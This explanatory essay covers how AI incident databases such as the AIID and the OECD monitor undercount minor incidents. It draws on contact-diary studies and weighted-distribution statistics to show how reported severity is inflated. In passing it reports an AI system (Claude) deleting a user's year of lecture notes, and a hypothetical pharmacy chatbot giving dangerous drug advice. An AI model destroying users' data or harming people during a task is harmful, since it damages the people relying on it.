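# Estimating true AI incident rates when severe incidents are more likely to be reported

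## What do AI incident databases record, and what is a true incident rate?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or near harm. Examples include a driverless taxi hitting a cyclist, a lawyer filing a brief that cites court cases a chatbot invented, and police arresting the wrong person based on a face-recognition match. Several organisations keep public databases of these incidents, built mostly from news articles. Engineers, regulators and insurers use them to learn what goes wrong and how often.

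It is hard to tell from incident databases how often AI incidents happen, because an event is recorded only if someone noticed it, connected it with an AI system and told somebody else. People are more likely to do all three after a death than after losing a few hours of work. The databases therefore contain an unknown fraction of all incidents, and that fraction is probably much smaller for minor incidents than for severe ones. Estimating the true incident rate requires estimating how many incidents are missing, which starts with understanding how events get into the databases.

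### Two databases, two ways of counting

Anyone may submit a news article, court filing or social media post to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide whether it describes an incident and whether that incident is already on file. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. Editors record what public sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a flailing robot qualifies if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if it senses the fault and shuts itself down.

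The editors also apply a but-for test, which excludes harms that would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, and they leave out "ordinary friction". They normally classify a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on as a product error or as an "issue", the guide's term for a harm that has yet to occur or come to light. This rule alone must exclude an enormous number of small failures.

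Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, and its *About* page encourages people to send in doubtful cases, but most submissions come from a small group. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. The site's leaderboard credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents. Those incidents make up more than half of the database, so its contents partly depend on what one editor has time to read.

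Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in mid-2026. By September the newest entry on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was Incident 1697. That is a serial number, and editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates, so the total was probably a little lower. Larger figures also circulate because reports are counted separately from incidents. A report is one source document, and several can describe the same incident. eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) gives at least 1,500 incidents in June but 6,330 reports, only 403 of them about issues, or roughly four reports per incident.

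The other large database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It relies on software, whereas the AIID relies on editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. AIM takes the clusters tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes the clearly unrelated ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label the individual articles, and if most of these labels differ from the cluster's label, the cluster's label changes. Further models write the summary, assign a type and severity of harm, and look for existing entries about the same event.

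The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Warnings can qualify as hazards. One entry from December 2026 concerns a British regulator telling banks to prepare for AI undermining their encryption, which had not happened.

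The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026. By 1 December it held about 19,533 incidents and hazards combined, of which some 12,400 would be incidents if the mid-year proportions had not changed. These totals are approximate. The OECD figure was about 17,629 when the newest entries dated from 14 September, but an OECD page with entries two days newer gave about 17,048.

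The two databases differ more in growth rate than in size. AIM's total stood at about 18,935 on 10 November, according to the OECD page for that date, and grew by about 28 entries a day over the next three weeks. The AIID added 148 incident numbers from May through July, fewer than two a day. Both draw mainly on the news and cover the same world, so most of that gap must come from how the two projects collect, sort and merge their material.

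There is also no agreed definition of an incident that would settle which count is more accurate. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is as of July 2025, and adopted a working definition that includes near misses. A near miss can count as an incident in the AIID and a hazard in AIM.

### How an event becomes an entry

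Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database. The harm has to be detectable (detection), and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). A record has to exist and survive (recording), then reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database has to pick up the report (capture), and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

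A pharmacy chain's chatbot might be involved in two incidents, one minor and one severe. In the minor one, a customer asks when to take a tablet, the chatbot wrongly advises taking it on an empty stomach, and the customer feels sick for an afternoon. In the severe one, the chatbot tells a customer that a common painkiller is safe to take with blood thinners. The customer takes both, bleeds internally and spends two weeks in intensive care.

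The nauseous customer may not notice that anything went wrong, and if they do, they will probably blame their lunch. The chat history may still be on their phone, and they might complain to a friend, but few people call a newspaper about a stomach ache. Even if a local website mentions it, a volunteer or a news service still has to find the article, and an editor may then decide that an afternoon of nausea is too minor to count as an incident.

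A patient in intensive care will be noticed, and doctors will ask what the patient took and why. The hospital will keep their notes, though some doctors will write down a drug interaction and never hear about the chatbot. The family may go to a lawyer or a reporter, or may accept a settlement and keep quiet. If the story does come out, several outlets will probably run it, so an incident database is likely to pick it up, and no database editor would doubt that it qualifies.

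The probabilities below are made up to show the arithmetic. Each is the chance that an incident passes a step, given that it passed all the earlier ones.

| Step | Minor: an afternoon of nausea | Severe: two weeks in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Attribution | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Recording | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Disclosure | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Capture | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Scope | 0.50 | 1.00 |
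| All six | 0.0005 | 0.32 |

The bottom row is the product of the six above it. About one severe incident in three passes all six steps, compared with one minor incident in 2,000. The two cases differ by at most a factor of twelve at any single step, but their products differ by a factor of more than 600. Mengesha and colleagues describe this effect when they write that reporting biases "compound multiplicatively". Repairing one step therefore helps less than one might hope. Even if every customer with a recorded complaint went straight to a journalist, the minor incident's chance of passing all six steps would rise only to one in 100.

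Factors other than severity also affect these numbers. In November 2026 AIM listed a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of lecture notes that the owner later recovered. The harm was small, but the case probably made the news because the owner was a law professor at the University of Chicago. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it. The harm is real and widespread, but no victim has the money to pursue it and no journalist writes about it. Any statement about how detection rises with severity therefore describes an average across very different cases.

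### Severity, exposure and the true rate

**Severity** is how much harm an incident did, on a stated scale. In MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, for example, a language model rates every AIID incident in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The model rates incidents one at a time, so the ratings miss harms that build up across many events.

**Exposure** is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. The natural unit is conversations for a chatbot, miles for a driverless car, and decisions for a system that screens loan applications.

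The **true incident rate** is the number of incidents of a defined kind, reported or not, divided by exposure. The rate depends on that definition. Mengesha and colleagues suggest fixing four things before counting: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts, and over what period. For the pharmacy, the question might be how many of the conversations in which customers ask the chatbot about a medicine end, each year, with a customer harmed by following the answer.

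A database entry often can't serve as the unit for such a count. In 2026 the AIID recorded a single incident for a report that Discord's automated moderation had wrongly banned more than 8,000 users. One could reasonably count this as one event or as more than 8,000, and the choice changes its contribution to the rate by the same factor. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Editors can treat it as one long incident or as a separate incident for each family.

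**Detection probability** is the chance that an incident ends up in the data under analysis after all six steps. In the example, the detection probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.32. The **detection curve**, π(*s*), gives the detection probability at each severity *s*. The average detection probability, π̄, is the average of π(*s*) over every incident that occurred, so more common severity levels have more weight.

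These quantities fit together in one identity:

expected reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × average detection probability

or, in symbols, *R* = *E* × λ × π̄. "Reports" here means distinct incidents that reach the database, however many articles each one generates. The count is an expected one because chance decides which particular incidents get through.

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot handles 50 million conversations a year and one in 5,000 leads to harm. That makes 10,000 incidents, of which we assume 9,900 are minor and 100 are severe. The database should receive about 5 minor incidents (9,900 × 0.0005) and 32 severe ones (100 × 0.32), or 37 in all. The average detection probability is therefore 37 in 10,000, just under 0.4 per cent.

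If the count doubles to 74 the following year, customers may have held twice as many conversations, or an update may have made the chatbot wrong twice as often. It could also be that nothing about the chatbot or its use changed, but a newspaper started asking readers for their stories, which doubled the average detection probability. These causes can also combine. If use triples, the rate of harm halves, and the average detection probability rises by a third, the count is again 74, even though the chatbot has become twice as safe per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues object to reading raw counts as risk because a single count is not enough to work out the amount of use, the rate of harm and the detection probability.

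Knowing the exposure is not enough to recover the true incident rate. If the pharmacy published its conversation count of 50 million, an analyst could calculate a rate of 7.4 reported incidents per 10 million conversations, but the true rate in the example is 2,000 per 10 million. The calculation gives λ × π̄, the true rate multiplied by the average chance that an incident is reported. If the entries are genuine and distinct, the count is still a lower bound on the number of incidents.

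The identity's detection term, π̄, also changes in real data, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. The AIID's summer additions include a cluster of incidents from Kosovo, which Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup*. After noticing reports of manipulated media around an election there, Atherton searched back through local coverage and collected earlier cases that the foreign press had mostly ignored. The editor's search raised π̄ for Kosovo, and he warns readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of how often harm occurred.

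Epidemiologists face a similar problem. To predict how an infection will spread, they need to know how many contacts people have, and for a long time they mainly asked people to list them in a diary. People are more likely to remember an hour-long lunch than a two-minute chat, so longer contacts are more likely to be recorded, just as more severe AI incidents are. In this comparison, days of observation are the exposure, contacts per person per day are the rate, and the chance that a contact of a given length appears in the diary is the detection curve. Mengesha and colleagues draw a broader parallel between AI systems and pathogens, noting that both encounter populations of unknown size and that reporting is patchy. Contact researchers can also give the same people wearable sensors, which log even the short chats that nobody remembers, but people who count AI incidents mostly have no equivalent.

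## How do contact studies find the contacts that people fail to report?

Contact researchers find missing contacts by recording the same people in two ways at once and checking which contacts appear in only one record. Mastrandrea, Fournet and Barrat (2015), in *Contact Patterns in a High School*, did this with nine classes preparing for competitive entrance exams at a school in Marseille. These students had lessons and lunch mostly apart from the rest of the school, which made them convenient to study because a sensor only records contact with someone else wearing one.

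For a week in December 2013, 327 of the 379 students wore a badge on their chest. Two badges exchange radio signals when their wearers face each other within about a metre and a half, and the system logs these signals every 20 seconds. On the Thursday, the researchers also handed out paper diaries and asked students to list everyone they had been face to face with at school that day. For each person, students estimated the total time as up to 5 minutes, 5 to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or longer. Only 120 students returned a diary.

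The researchers had both sensor and diary records for 109 students. They treated each pair of students who met during the day as one **link**, and added up all the time the pair spent face to face. A link counted as reported if either student listed it in their diary. The sensors found 488 links, of which students reported 202 and left out 286.

Most of the missing links were short. Students left out 258 of the 380 links that lasted less than 5 minutes in total (68 per cent), 16 of the 56 lasting 5 to 15 minutes (29 per cent), 12 of the 38 lasting 15 minutes to an hour (32 per cent), and none of the 14 lasting more than an hour. With duration standing in for severity, these figures give a measured detection curve, in which the probability of detection is about 0.3 for the shortest links, 0.7 for the middle two groups and 1 for the longest.

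The top of that curve is based on only 14 contacts. Even if students forgot one in five of their longest contacts, there would be a 4 per cent chance of finding all 14 in the diaries.

The links that students reported in their diaries lasted 934 seconds on average, and the unreported ones lasted 156 seconds. The average for all 488 links was 480 seconds. The diaries contained 41 per cent of the links but about 81 per cent of the time students spent face to face, which is calculated by multiplying the average durations by the number of links.

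### Results from a conference and an American school

Smieszek, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Contact diaries versus wearable proximity sensors in measuring contact patterns*, made a similar comparison at an epidemiology conference in Germany. For one day, 76 people wore badges and kept a diary of their contacts with each other. They reported 34 per cent of the contacts that the sensors timed at under 5 minutes, 78 per cent of those lasting 5 to 15 minutes and 94 per cent of those lasting 15 minutes to an hour. (The paper also gives reporting probabilities of 72 to 94 per cent, which come from comparing pairs of diaries with each other.)

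Of the sensor records with no matching diary entry, 87 per cent lasted a minute or less. For contacts lasting one to five minutes, agreement between the sensors and diaries was already above 60 per cent.

An earlier study at an American high school found much worse reporting. Smieszek, Barclay and colleagues (2014), in *How should social mixing be measured*, emailed students and staff an online survey the day after they had worn sensors. The share of sensor-recorded contacts that people reported again rose with the length of the contact, but from only 1.2 per cent to 65 per cent.

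| Duration by the sensors | Marseille: either student reported it | Conference: the person reported it | American school: the person reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 32% | 34% | 1.2% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 71% | 78% | 8.8% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 68% | 94% | 21.8% |
| Over an hour | 100% | too few to tell | 65.2% (1 to 4 hours) |

The percentages in the Marseille column are higher than the rate for individual students because either student in a link could report it in a diary. Counted per person, students in Marseille reported about 31 per cent of their sensor contacts, conference-goers 41 per cent and people at the American school 3.5 per cent. The curve slopes in the same direction in all three studies, but its height differs. The Marseille percentages therefore can't be used to correct a survey in Pennsylvania, let alone a database of AI incidents.

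Some of the differences have plausible explanations. The conference-goers were mostly scientists, who are used to questionnaires and want good data, and they had relatively few contacts to remember. At the American school, people had to recall the previous day and press a button to add each further contact. Female participants at that school also reported more of their contacts of 15 minutes to an hour than male participants did (31 per cent on average, compared with 19 per cent), although the conference study found no such difference for short contacts.

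People are also poor judges of how much they leave out. At the conference, nearly 80 per cent of those who answered the question thought they had reported the right number of contacts. Their diaries differed from the sensor count by a median of four contacts, compared with five for those who admitted underreporting.

### Errors in both records

A contact may be missing from a diary because it didn't meet the diary's definition, rather than because somebody forgot it. The conference diaries covered physical contact and conversations of at least ten words, whereas the sensors logged anyone who stood face to face. Two strangers who faced each other in a coffee queue without speaking would appear in the sensor data but correctly leave each other out of their diaries. At the American school, Smieszek and colleagues attributed only a third to a half of the gap between survey and sensors to underreporting,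 and the rest to the two methods defining a contact differently.

The same problem would arise with a complete log of a chatbot's errors. The log would include thousands of wrong answers that nobody relied on, and the AI Incident Database's editors deliberately leave those out. Dividing the number of database entries by the number of logged errors would therefore greatly underestimate the share of incidents that get reported.

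The sensors also miss contacts. In Marseille, the diaries contained 85 links with no sensor record, and students had put 27 of these in the longest duration category. Some may be mistakes, but the badges detect people only when they face each other, so two friends who talk side by side can go unrecorded. *Impact of spatially constrained sampling of temporal contact networks* (Vestergaard, Valdano and colleagues, 2016) describes how contacts are also missed when badges have to send their data to fixed radio receivers and people meet out of range. The conference study had no receivers in the canteen or outdoors, and one participant kept the badge in a backpack. If all 85 extra links in Marseille were real, the 109 students had at least 573 links that day, and the sensors missed 15 per cent of them.

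The diaries were least reliable on duration. Of the 202 links that appeared in both records, 133 (66 per cent) had a longer duration category in the diaries than in the sensor data, and only nine had a shorter one. Students put 51 links that the sensors timed at under 5 minutes into the category for more than an hour. When two students disagreed, the researchers used the longer answer, but 63 per cent of the shared links were still overstated when they used the shorter answer instead.

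One explanation, which Smieszek and colleagues give for similar results at the conference, is that people count a whole meeting as a contact, while the sensors count only the moments when people face each other. Whatever the cause, it would be a mistake to draw a detection curve from the diary durations. A detection curve for AI incidents would have the same weakness unless somebody measured severity independently, because an incident's severity rating usually comes from the same news coverage that revealed it.

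Even so, the diaries gave a good picture of which classes mixed with which. For each pair of classes, Mastrandrea and colleagues calculated the number of links as a share of all possible links between them. They made one table of these shares from the diaries and another from the sensors, leaving out three classes in which hardly anyone had filled in a diary, and found a similarity of 97 per cent. This measure compares the pattern of the two tables and ignores their overall level, so it can be high even when students omit half their contacts. It also tends to be higher when most contacts happen inside a class, as they did here.

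*Age-specific social mixing of school-aged children in a US setting* reports a similar result for age groups, from Pittsburgh. Children reported fewer and longer contacts in surveys than their sensors recorded, but after the researchers adjusted for the contacts expected from random mixing, both methods showed much the same pattern of who met whom. Incomplete reports can therefore be useful for comparing groups if people in every group leave out a similar share.

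### A model of what people leave out

In the Marseille study, 135 students also named their friends at the school. Over the week, 86 per cent of the pairs who were friends had at least one contact, but only 28 per cent of the pairs who had a contact were friends. The share who were friends rises to 45 per cent among pairs who spent more than a minute together and 58 per cent among those who spent more than three. All the pairs who spent more than about two and a half hours together were friends. A list of friends therefore favours long contacts, much like a contact diary that leaves out most short conversations.

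Fournet and Barrat (2016), in *Epidemic risk from friendship network data*, used this pattern to build a model of incomplete reporting, which they call EGOref. It starts with a complete network, such as the one from the sensors, and removes links in four steps:

1. Draw *N* people at random. These are the respondents.
2. For each respondent *i*, add up the time they spent with all their contacts. Call the total *S*ᵢ.
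3. For each of their contacts *j*, keep the link with probability min(*p* · *W*ᵢⱼ / *S*ᵢ, 1), where *W*ᵢⱼ is the time *i* and *j* spent together.
4. Delete every link to a person who is not a respondent.

The fraction *W*ᵢⱼ / *S*ᵢ is the share of a respondent's contact time that went to one person. The number *p* is the same for everyone and sets how many contacts people report. A respondent's shares add up to 1, so they name *p* contacts on average, or fewer if any of the probabilities are capped at 1.

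Suppose Ana spent 100 minutes with four people, and *p* is 2. She names Ben, who had 60 of those minutes, with probability min(2 × 60/100, 1) = 1, and Eve, who had two minutes, with probability 2 × 2/100 = 0.04. Fournet and Barrat (2017) point out in *Estimating the epidemic risk using non-uniformly sampled contact data* that if the person at the other end of a link is also a respondent, they can name it too, so the link is lost only if both leave it out.

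| Contact | Minutes with Ana | Chance that Ana names them | Their own total minutes | Chance that they name Ana | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 60 | 1.00 | 120 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chloe | 30 | 0.60 | 120 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Dan | 8 | 0.16 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Eve | 2 | 0.04 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

If all five take part, the data will contain on average 2.4 of Ana's four links, but 88 per cent of her contact time. The Marseille diaries had the same kind of imbalance. Dan is more likely to name Ana than she is to name him, because eight minutes is a fifth of his contact time and less than a tenth of hers. In this model, a contact's chance of being reported depends on how long it lasted and what else the person did that day.

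Fournet and Barrat found that *p* had to be about 31.3 for 135 randomly chosen students to end up with 413 links, the number in the friendship survey. A typical student had about 6.4 hours of recorded contact during the week. With *p* at 31.3, any of that student's contacts totalling 12 minutes or more is certain to be picked, while one totalling two minutes has a 16 per cent chance.

The model assumes that the probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, but in the Marseille diaries the reported share hardly changed between 5 minutes and an hour. It also assumes that every reported link is real, although 14 per cent of the friendships had no recorded contact.

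### People who do not take part and contacts that people omit

In the model, steps 1 and 4 remove people who do not take part, along with all their contacts, long or short. Step 3 removes contacts that respondents omit, most of which are short.

In the Marseille data, the full sensor network had 5,818 links among 327 students. Drawing 135 students at random leaves 987 links on average, and omissions then reduce these to 413. Most of the missing links therefore involve a student who did not take part.

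However, the two losses affect rates differently. *Compensating for population sampling in simulations of epidemic spread* (Génois, Vestergaard and colleagues, 2015) shows that when a random fraction *f* of people drop out, the average number of contacts per remaining person falls to (1 − *f*) times its old value. The number of people each could have met falls by nearly the same factor, so the **density** of the network, which is the number of links divided by the number of possible links, stays the same. For example, if each of 101 people has met 20 of the other 100 and half of the group drop out, each remaining person will have met about 10 of the remaining 50, which is still a fifth.

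Omissions lower the network's density. It was 0.11 both in the full Marseille network and among 135 random students, but 0.05 after the model omitted contacts. Fournet and Barrat (2017) confirmed that the sampled network's density rises with *p* and does not depend on how many people respond.

AI incident databases have both kinds of loss. The AI Incident Database lacked many cases from Kosovo, however serious, until its lead editor searched the local press, much as if Kosovo had not taken part. The pharmacy customer's afternoon of nausea, by contrast, would be missing even in a country whose newspapers the editors read every day. If an analyst could exclude the places and companies that the database does not cover, along with their share of use, the first loss would not bias the rate for the remainder. That rate would still be too low because the database misses minor incidents in the places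 it does cover.

This argument works only if the missing people are similar to the rest, which is only partly true even in Marseille. Mastrandrea and colleagues found no significant difference between the individual contact patterns of students who filled in diaries and those who did not. But the friendship survey's respondents had 1,235 links among themselves, a quarter more than the same number of randomly chosen students would have had. This is probably because they came disproportionately from certain classes, with 28 from one biology class and only three from one of the mathematics classes. Classmates meet more often than other students, so respondents who share a class will seem unusually sociable as a group.

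Researchers can reduce both losses, but reducing one may increase the other. Surveying the same people again saves on recruitment, but repeat participants tend to report fewer of their contacts, which *Towards pandemic preparedness* (2024) calls "reporting fatigue". For *Social contact patterns in the United Kingdom following the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers recruited people a day ahead and prompted them to list their contacts as they went along. Only 58 per cent of adults said they had done so, and the researchers thought some people might still have forgotten brief interactions with strangers.

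### Why simulated epidemics come out too small

Epidemiologists use contact data to simulate how far an infection would spread. In Fournet and Barrat's simulations, one random student starts infected. The infection passes between two students at a rate proportional to the time they spend together, and infected students recover and become immune. The size of the epidemic, meaning the share of students who have caught the infection by the end, was far smaller with the friendship survey than with the sensor data.

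People who are missing from the data can't catch or spread the infection in the simulation, so they are effectively immune. Their absence also protects everyone else by removing the transmission routes that ran through them. As Génois and colleagues deleted more people from complete sensor data, large simulated outbreaks became rarer and eventually stopped.

When contacts are omitted, the data lose routes between the people who remain. A two-minute chat is unlikely to transmit an infection, but such chats are very common and provide many of the connections between separate groups. In Marseille, links between different classes made up 31 per cent of all links but only 7 per cent of contact time, so the average link between classes was about a sixth as long as one within a class. A filter that favours long contacts will mostly remove the links that could carry an infection out of the class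 where it started.

To test whether it matters which links are missing, Fournet and Barrat deleted links at random until 413 remained among 135 students, as in the friendship survey. The simulated epidemics were still larger than those based on the survey. When their duration-dependent model deleted the same number of links, the epidemics closely matched the survey's. Long contacts tend to form tight groups in which a student's friends also know each other, so the infection keeps returning to people who have already had it. The model reproduced only part of this clustering, and its largest epidemics were somewhat too big. It has also been tested this way only once, because no other data set combined sensors with a friendship survey.

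Missing contacts make simulated outbreaks smaller, while the overstated durations in the diaries make them larger. In *How to Estimate Epidemic Risk from Incomplete Contact Diaries Data?*, Mastrandrea and Barrat (2016) ran simulations on the Marseille diaries. When they replaced the students' reported durations with realistic ones from the sensors, the infection never reached more than half of the students. When they used the reported durations, the infection often stayed within one or a few classes, but when it spread further it infected nearly everybody. The two errors produced some outbreaks that were too small and others that were too large, rather than cancelling out.

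Fournet and Barrat also tried to find out which loss shrinks the simulated epidemics more. When they removed only the non-respondents and kept every contact among the students who had answered the friendship survey, the epidemics were only moderately too small. When they also removed the contacts that respondents had left out, the epidemics were much smaller. They then varied the number of respondents and the share of contacts that respondents report, and found that they had to raise both to get the epidemic size right. Even if every student filled in the survey, the simulated epidemic would be too small if they still left out their short contacts.

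## What happens to counts and averages when severe events are easier to detect?

The effect of missing minor AI incidents depends on how severe incidents really are and on how the chance of detection changes with severity. This effect is easier to calculate than the effect of missing contacts in a simulated epidemic, because a list of incidents has no network. Missing contacts break links in the epidemic's network, which makes the simulated epidemic smaller.

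The general theory comes partly from a problem in measuring skulls. Before the First World War, excavators at Jebel Moya in Sudan dug up more than 3,000 skeletal parts, but only 98 skulls were in good enough condition to study when the statistician C. R. Rao analysed them in Cambridge in 1946 (Pyne 2020, *On Weighted Distributions and Applications*). Rao wanted to know the average skull capacity of the people buried there, and the usual method was to average the skulls that could be measured. *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment* (Rao 1984) explains that this average is too low because large skulls seem to break more easily, which leaves smaller ones intact. In two series of skulls, the intact ones had a lower average capacity than the broken ones, whose capacity Rao estimated from their remaining dimensions.

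The same formula covers large skulls, which are less likely to survive and enter the data, and severe AI incidents, which are more likely to be recorded.

### From true severities to reported ones

Let *f*(*s*) be the true severity distribution, meaning the share of all incidents at each severity *s*. The chance that an incident has severity *s* and also gets reported is *f*(*s*) multiplied by the detection probability π(*s*). Adding this up over all severities gives π̄, the average detection probability. The distribution of severity among reported incidents, *g*(*s*), is therefore

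*g*(*s*) = π(*s*) *f*(*s*) / π̄, where π̄ = ∫ π(*s*) *f*(*s*) d*s*

Statisticians call *g* a **weighted distribution** because the detection curve gives some severities more weight than others. Ronald Fisher studied a special case in 1934, examining how the way researchers find families affects their estimates of inherited traits. Rao presented the general form in 1963, and in the late 1970s he and G. P. Patil applied it to wildlife surveys and human families.

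If detection doubled at every severity, the numerator and denominator of the formula would both double and *g* would stay the same. The mix of severities in a database therefore depends on the ratios between detection rates at different severities, not on their overall level.

The effect can be large even when nobody forgets or hides anything. Rao describes a 1966 study in Morocco in which 3,000 tourists questioned in hotels reported an average stay of 17.8 days, while 12,321 questioned at the border as they left reported 9.0 days. Officials distrusted the hotel figure and discarded it. The hotel sample overrepresented long stays because a tourist who stays for two weeks is twice as likely to be in a hotel on the day of the survey as one who stays for a week.

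In a made-up example, one year has 10,000 minor AI incidents, 1,000 moderate ones and 100 severe ones.

| Severity | Incidents | Detection probability | Expected reports | Share of incidents | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 90.1% | 14.3% |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 9.0% | 28.6% |
| Severe | 100 | 40% | 40 | 0.9% | 57.1% |
| All | 11,100 | 0.63% on average | 70 | 100% | 100% |

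Somebody who read only the database would think that most AI incidents are severe, when in fact fewer than one in 100 are.

### Working back to the true total

An analyst who knows the detection probabilities can reverse the calculation. If one minor incident in 1,000 gets reported, each minor report stands for 1,000 incidents. Each moderate report stands for 50, and each severe one for 2.5. The estimated total is 10 × 1,000 + 20 × 50 + 40 × 2.5 = 11,100, which matches the true total.

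Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after the two people who proposed it in 1952. It estimates the total as the sum of 1/π(*s*ᵢ) over all reports *i*. It works because an incident with detection probability π adds 1/π to the sum if somebody reports it and nothing if nobody does, so it adds exactly 1 on average. The analyst doesn't need to know the true mix of severities. However, Aronow and Samii explain in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* that π has to be known and above zero for every member of the population, including those that never appear in the sample.

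Rao tried a related correction on a question with a known answer. He asked 1,206 male students at his lectures around the world how many brothers and sisters they had. Including the students themselves, their families had 3,734 boys and 2,501 girls, or 60 per cent boys. Families with many boys were overrepresented because a family with three sons is about three times as likely to have one in the lecture hall as a family with one son. When a family's chance of being included is proportional to its number of sons, the correction amounts to leaving each student out of his own family's count. This lowers the share of boys to 50.3 per cent, about what it should be.

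The same correction worked less well for 239 male professors, whose families still came out at 53.5 per cent boys. Rao concluded that a family's chance of producing a professor must rise faster than its number of sons, and suggested that men with many brothers get better qualifications to compete for jobs. He could tell that his weights were wrong only because he already knew roughly what share of children are boys, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents.

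### How fragile the corrected total is

In an ordinary survey, the statistician chooses how to draw the sample and so knows each person's chance of being in it. Nobody sets the probability that an AI incident is detected, so an analyst has to estimate it, either from the reports themselves or from a fuller count of some group. Small errors in that estimate can matter a great deal.

The estimated total in the example depends almost entirely on the detection probability for minor incidents, which is the hardest number to measure. If the analyst mistakenly sets it at 0.05 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, each minor report represents 2,000 incidents instead of 1,000, and the estimated total rises from 11,100 to 21,100 with the same 70 reports. Mistakenly setting the detection probability for severe incidents at 20 per cent instead of 40 per cent would raise the total only to 11,200.

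Yashchin (2005), in *Modeling of Risk Losses Based on Incomplete Data*, applied the same model to 225 company losses reported in the news. The estimated total rose from 250 to 1,125 when he replaced the fitted detection curve with one he found more plausible.

Even if every detection probability is right, chance adds a further error. With an expected count of ten minor reports, the actual number could easily be six or fifteen, and each extra report adds 1,000 to the estimated total. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives 95 per cent limits of 4.80 and 18.39 for a count of ten. There would be less than a 2.5 per cent chance of ten or more reports if the expected count were below 4.80, or of ten or fewer if it were above 18.39. Multiplying these limits by 1,000 gives a range of 4,800 to 18,390 minor incidents. The 20 moderate reports give a range of about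 610 to 1,540 incidents, and the 40 severe reports give about 70 to 140.

If incidents are reported independently of each other, each one contributes (1 − π)/π to the variance of the corrected total, which is 999 for a minor incident and 1.5 for a severe one. The standard deviation of the total is about 3,170, and minor incidents account for 99.5 per cent of the variance. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* says the estimator's main drawback is that a few very small detection probabilities can make the variance very large.

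The range should probably be even wider, because incidents are not always reported independently. A single newspaper investigation or an editor's search through the local press, like the one that added the cases from Kosovo, may reveal a dozen at once.

Collecting more data reduces the error due to chance but not the error in π. Ten years of similar data would include about 100 reports of minor incidents, enough to estimate the expected number of such reports to within roughly 20 per cent. But if the analyst used a detection probability of 0.1 per cent and the true one was 0.05 per cent, the estimate would approach half the true number of minor incidents, even as its margin of error shrank each year.

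### Incidents that never get reported

Some incidents may have no chance of reaching a database. If that were true of minor incidents in the example, 60 reports would remain and the corrected total would be 1,100, whether there had been 10,000 minor incidents or ten million. The correction works by giving reports more weight, and minor incidents would have no reports to weight. Changing the detection probabilities used for the other incidents would not fix this.

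Suppose the analyst knows that minor incidents have a detection probability of 0.1 per cent, and a year passes without a report of one. The upper 95 per cent limit for a count of zero is 3.69. Dividing this by the detection probability shows that there were probably fewer than about 3,700 minor incidents. If the detection probability were zero or unknown, the analyst couldn't set any upper limit, even though the database would look the same.

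One of Rao's examples shows what it takes to fill such a gap. Two parents can both carry the gene for albinism and have no albino children. Researchers can't tell these families from any others, so the families never enter the data. But each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of being albino, so geneticists can calculate that about 56 per cent (9 in 16) of two-child families with two carrier parents are missing. This calculation relies on the laws of inheritance rather than on the observed families, and no comparable law gives the number of minor AI incidents for every severe one.

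### What the model predicts

Under the model, when the probability of detection rises with severity, an incident database will undercount incidents and overstate their average severity. The most extreme incidents will seem more common, relative to ordinary ones, than they really are. Comparisons between groups will be reliable only if the groups have the same detection curve.

The counts are too low by a factor of 1/π̄, which is about 159 in the example. They would be too low even if every incident had the same chance of detection, as long as that chance was below 1.

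To see what happens to the average, suppose that a minor incident costs somebody one day, a moderate one ten days and a severe one 100 days. The average incident then costs 2.7 days, but the average reported incident costs 60. In general,

average reported severity = average true severity + Cov(*s*, π(*s*)) / π̄

The covariance, Cov, is positive if more severe incidents tend to have higher detection probabilities. A few exceptions, such as the law professor's lost lecture notes, make little difference as long as the tendency holds overall. For Rao's skulls, the covariance was negative, so the average came out too low.

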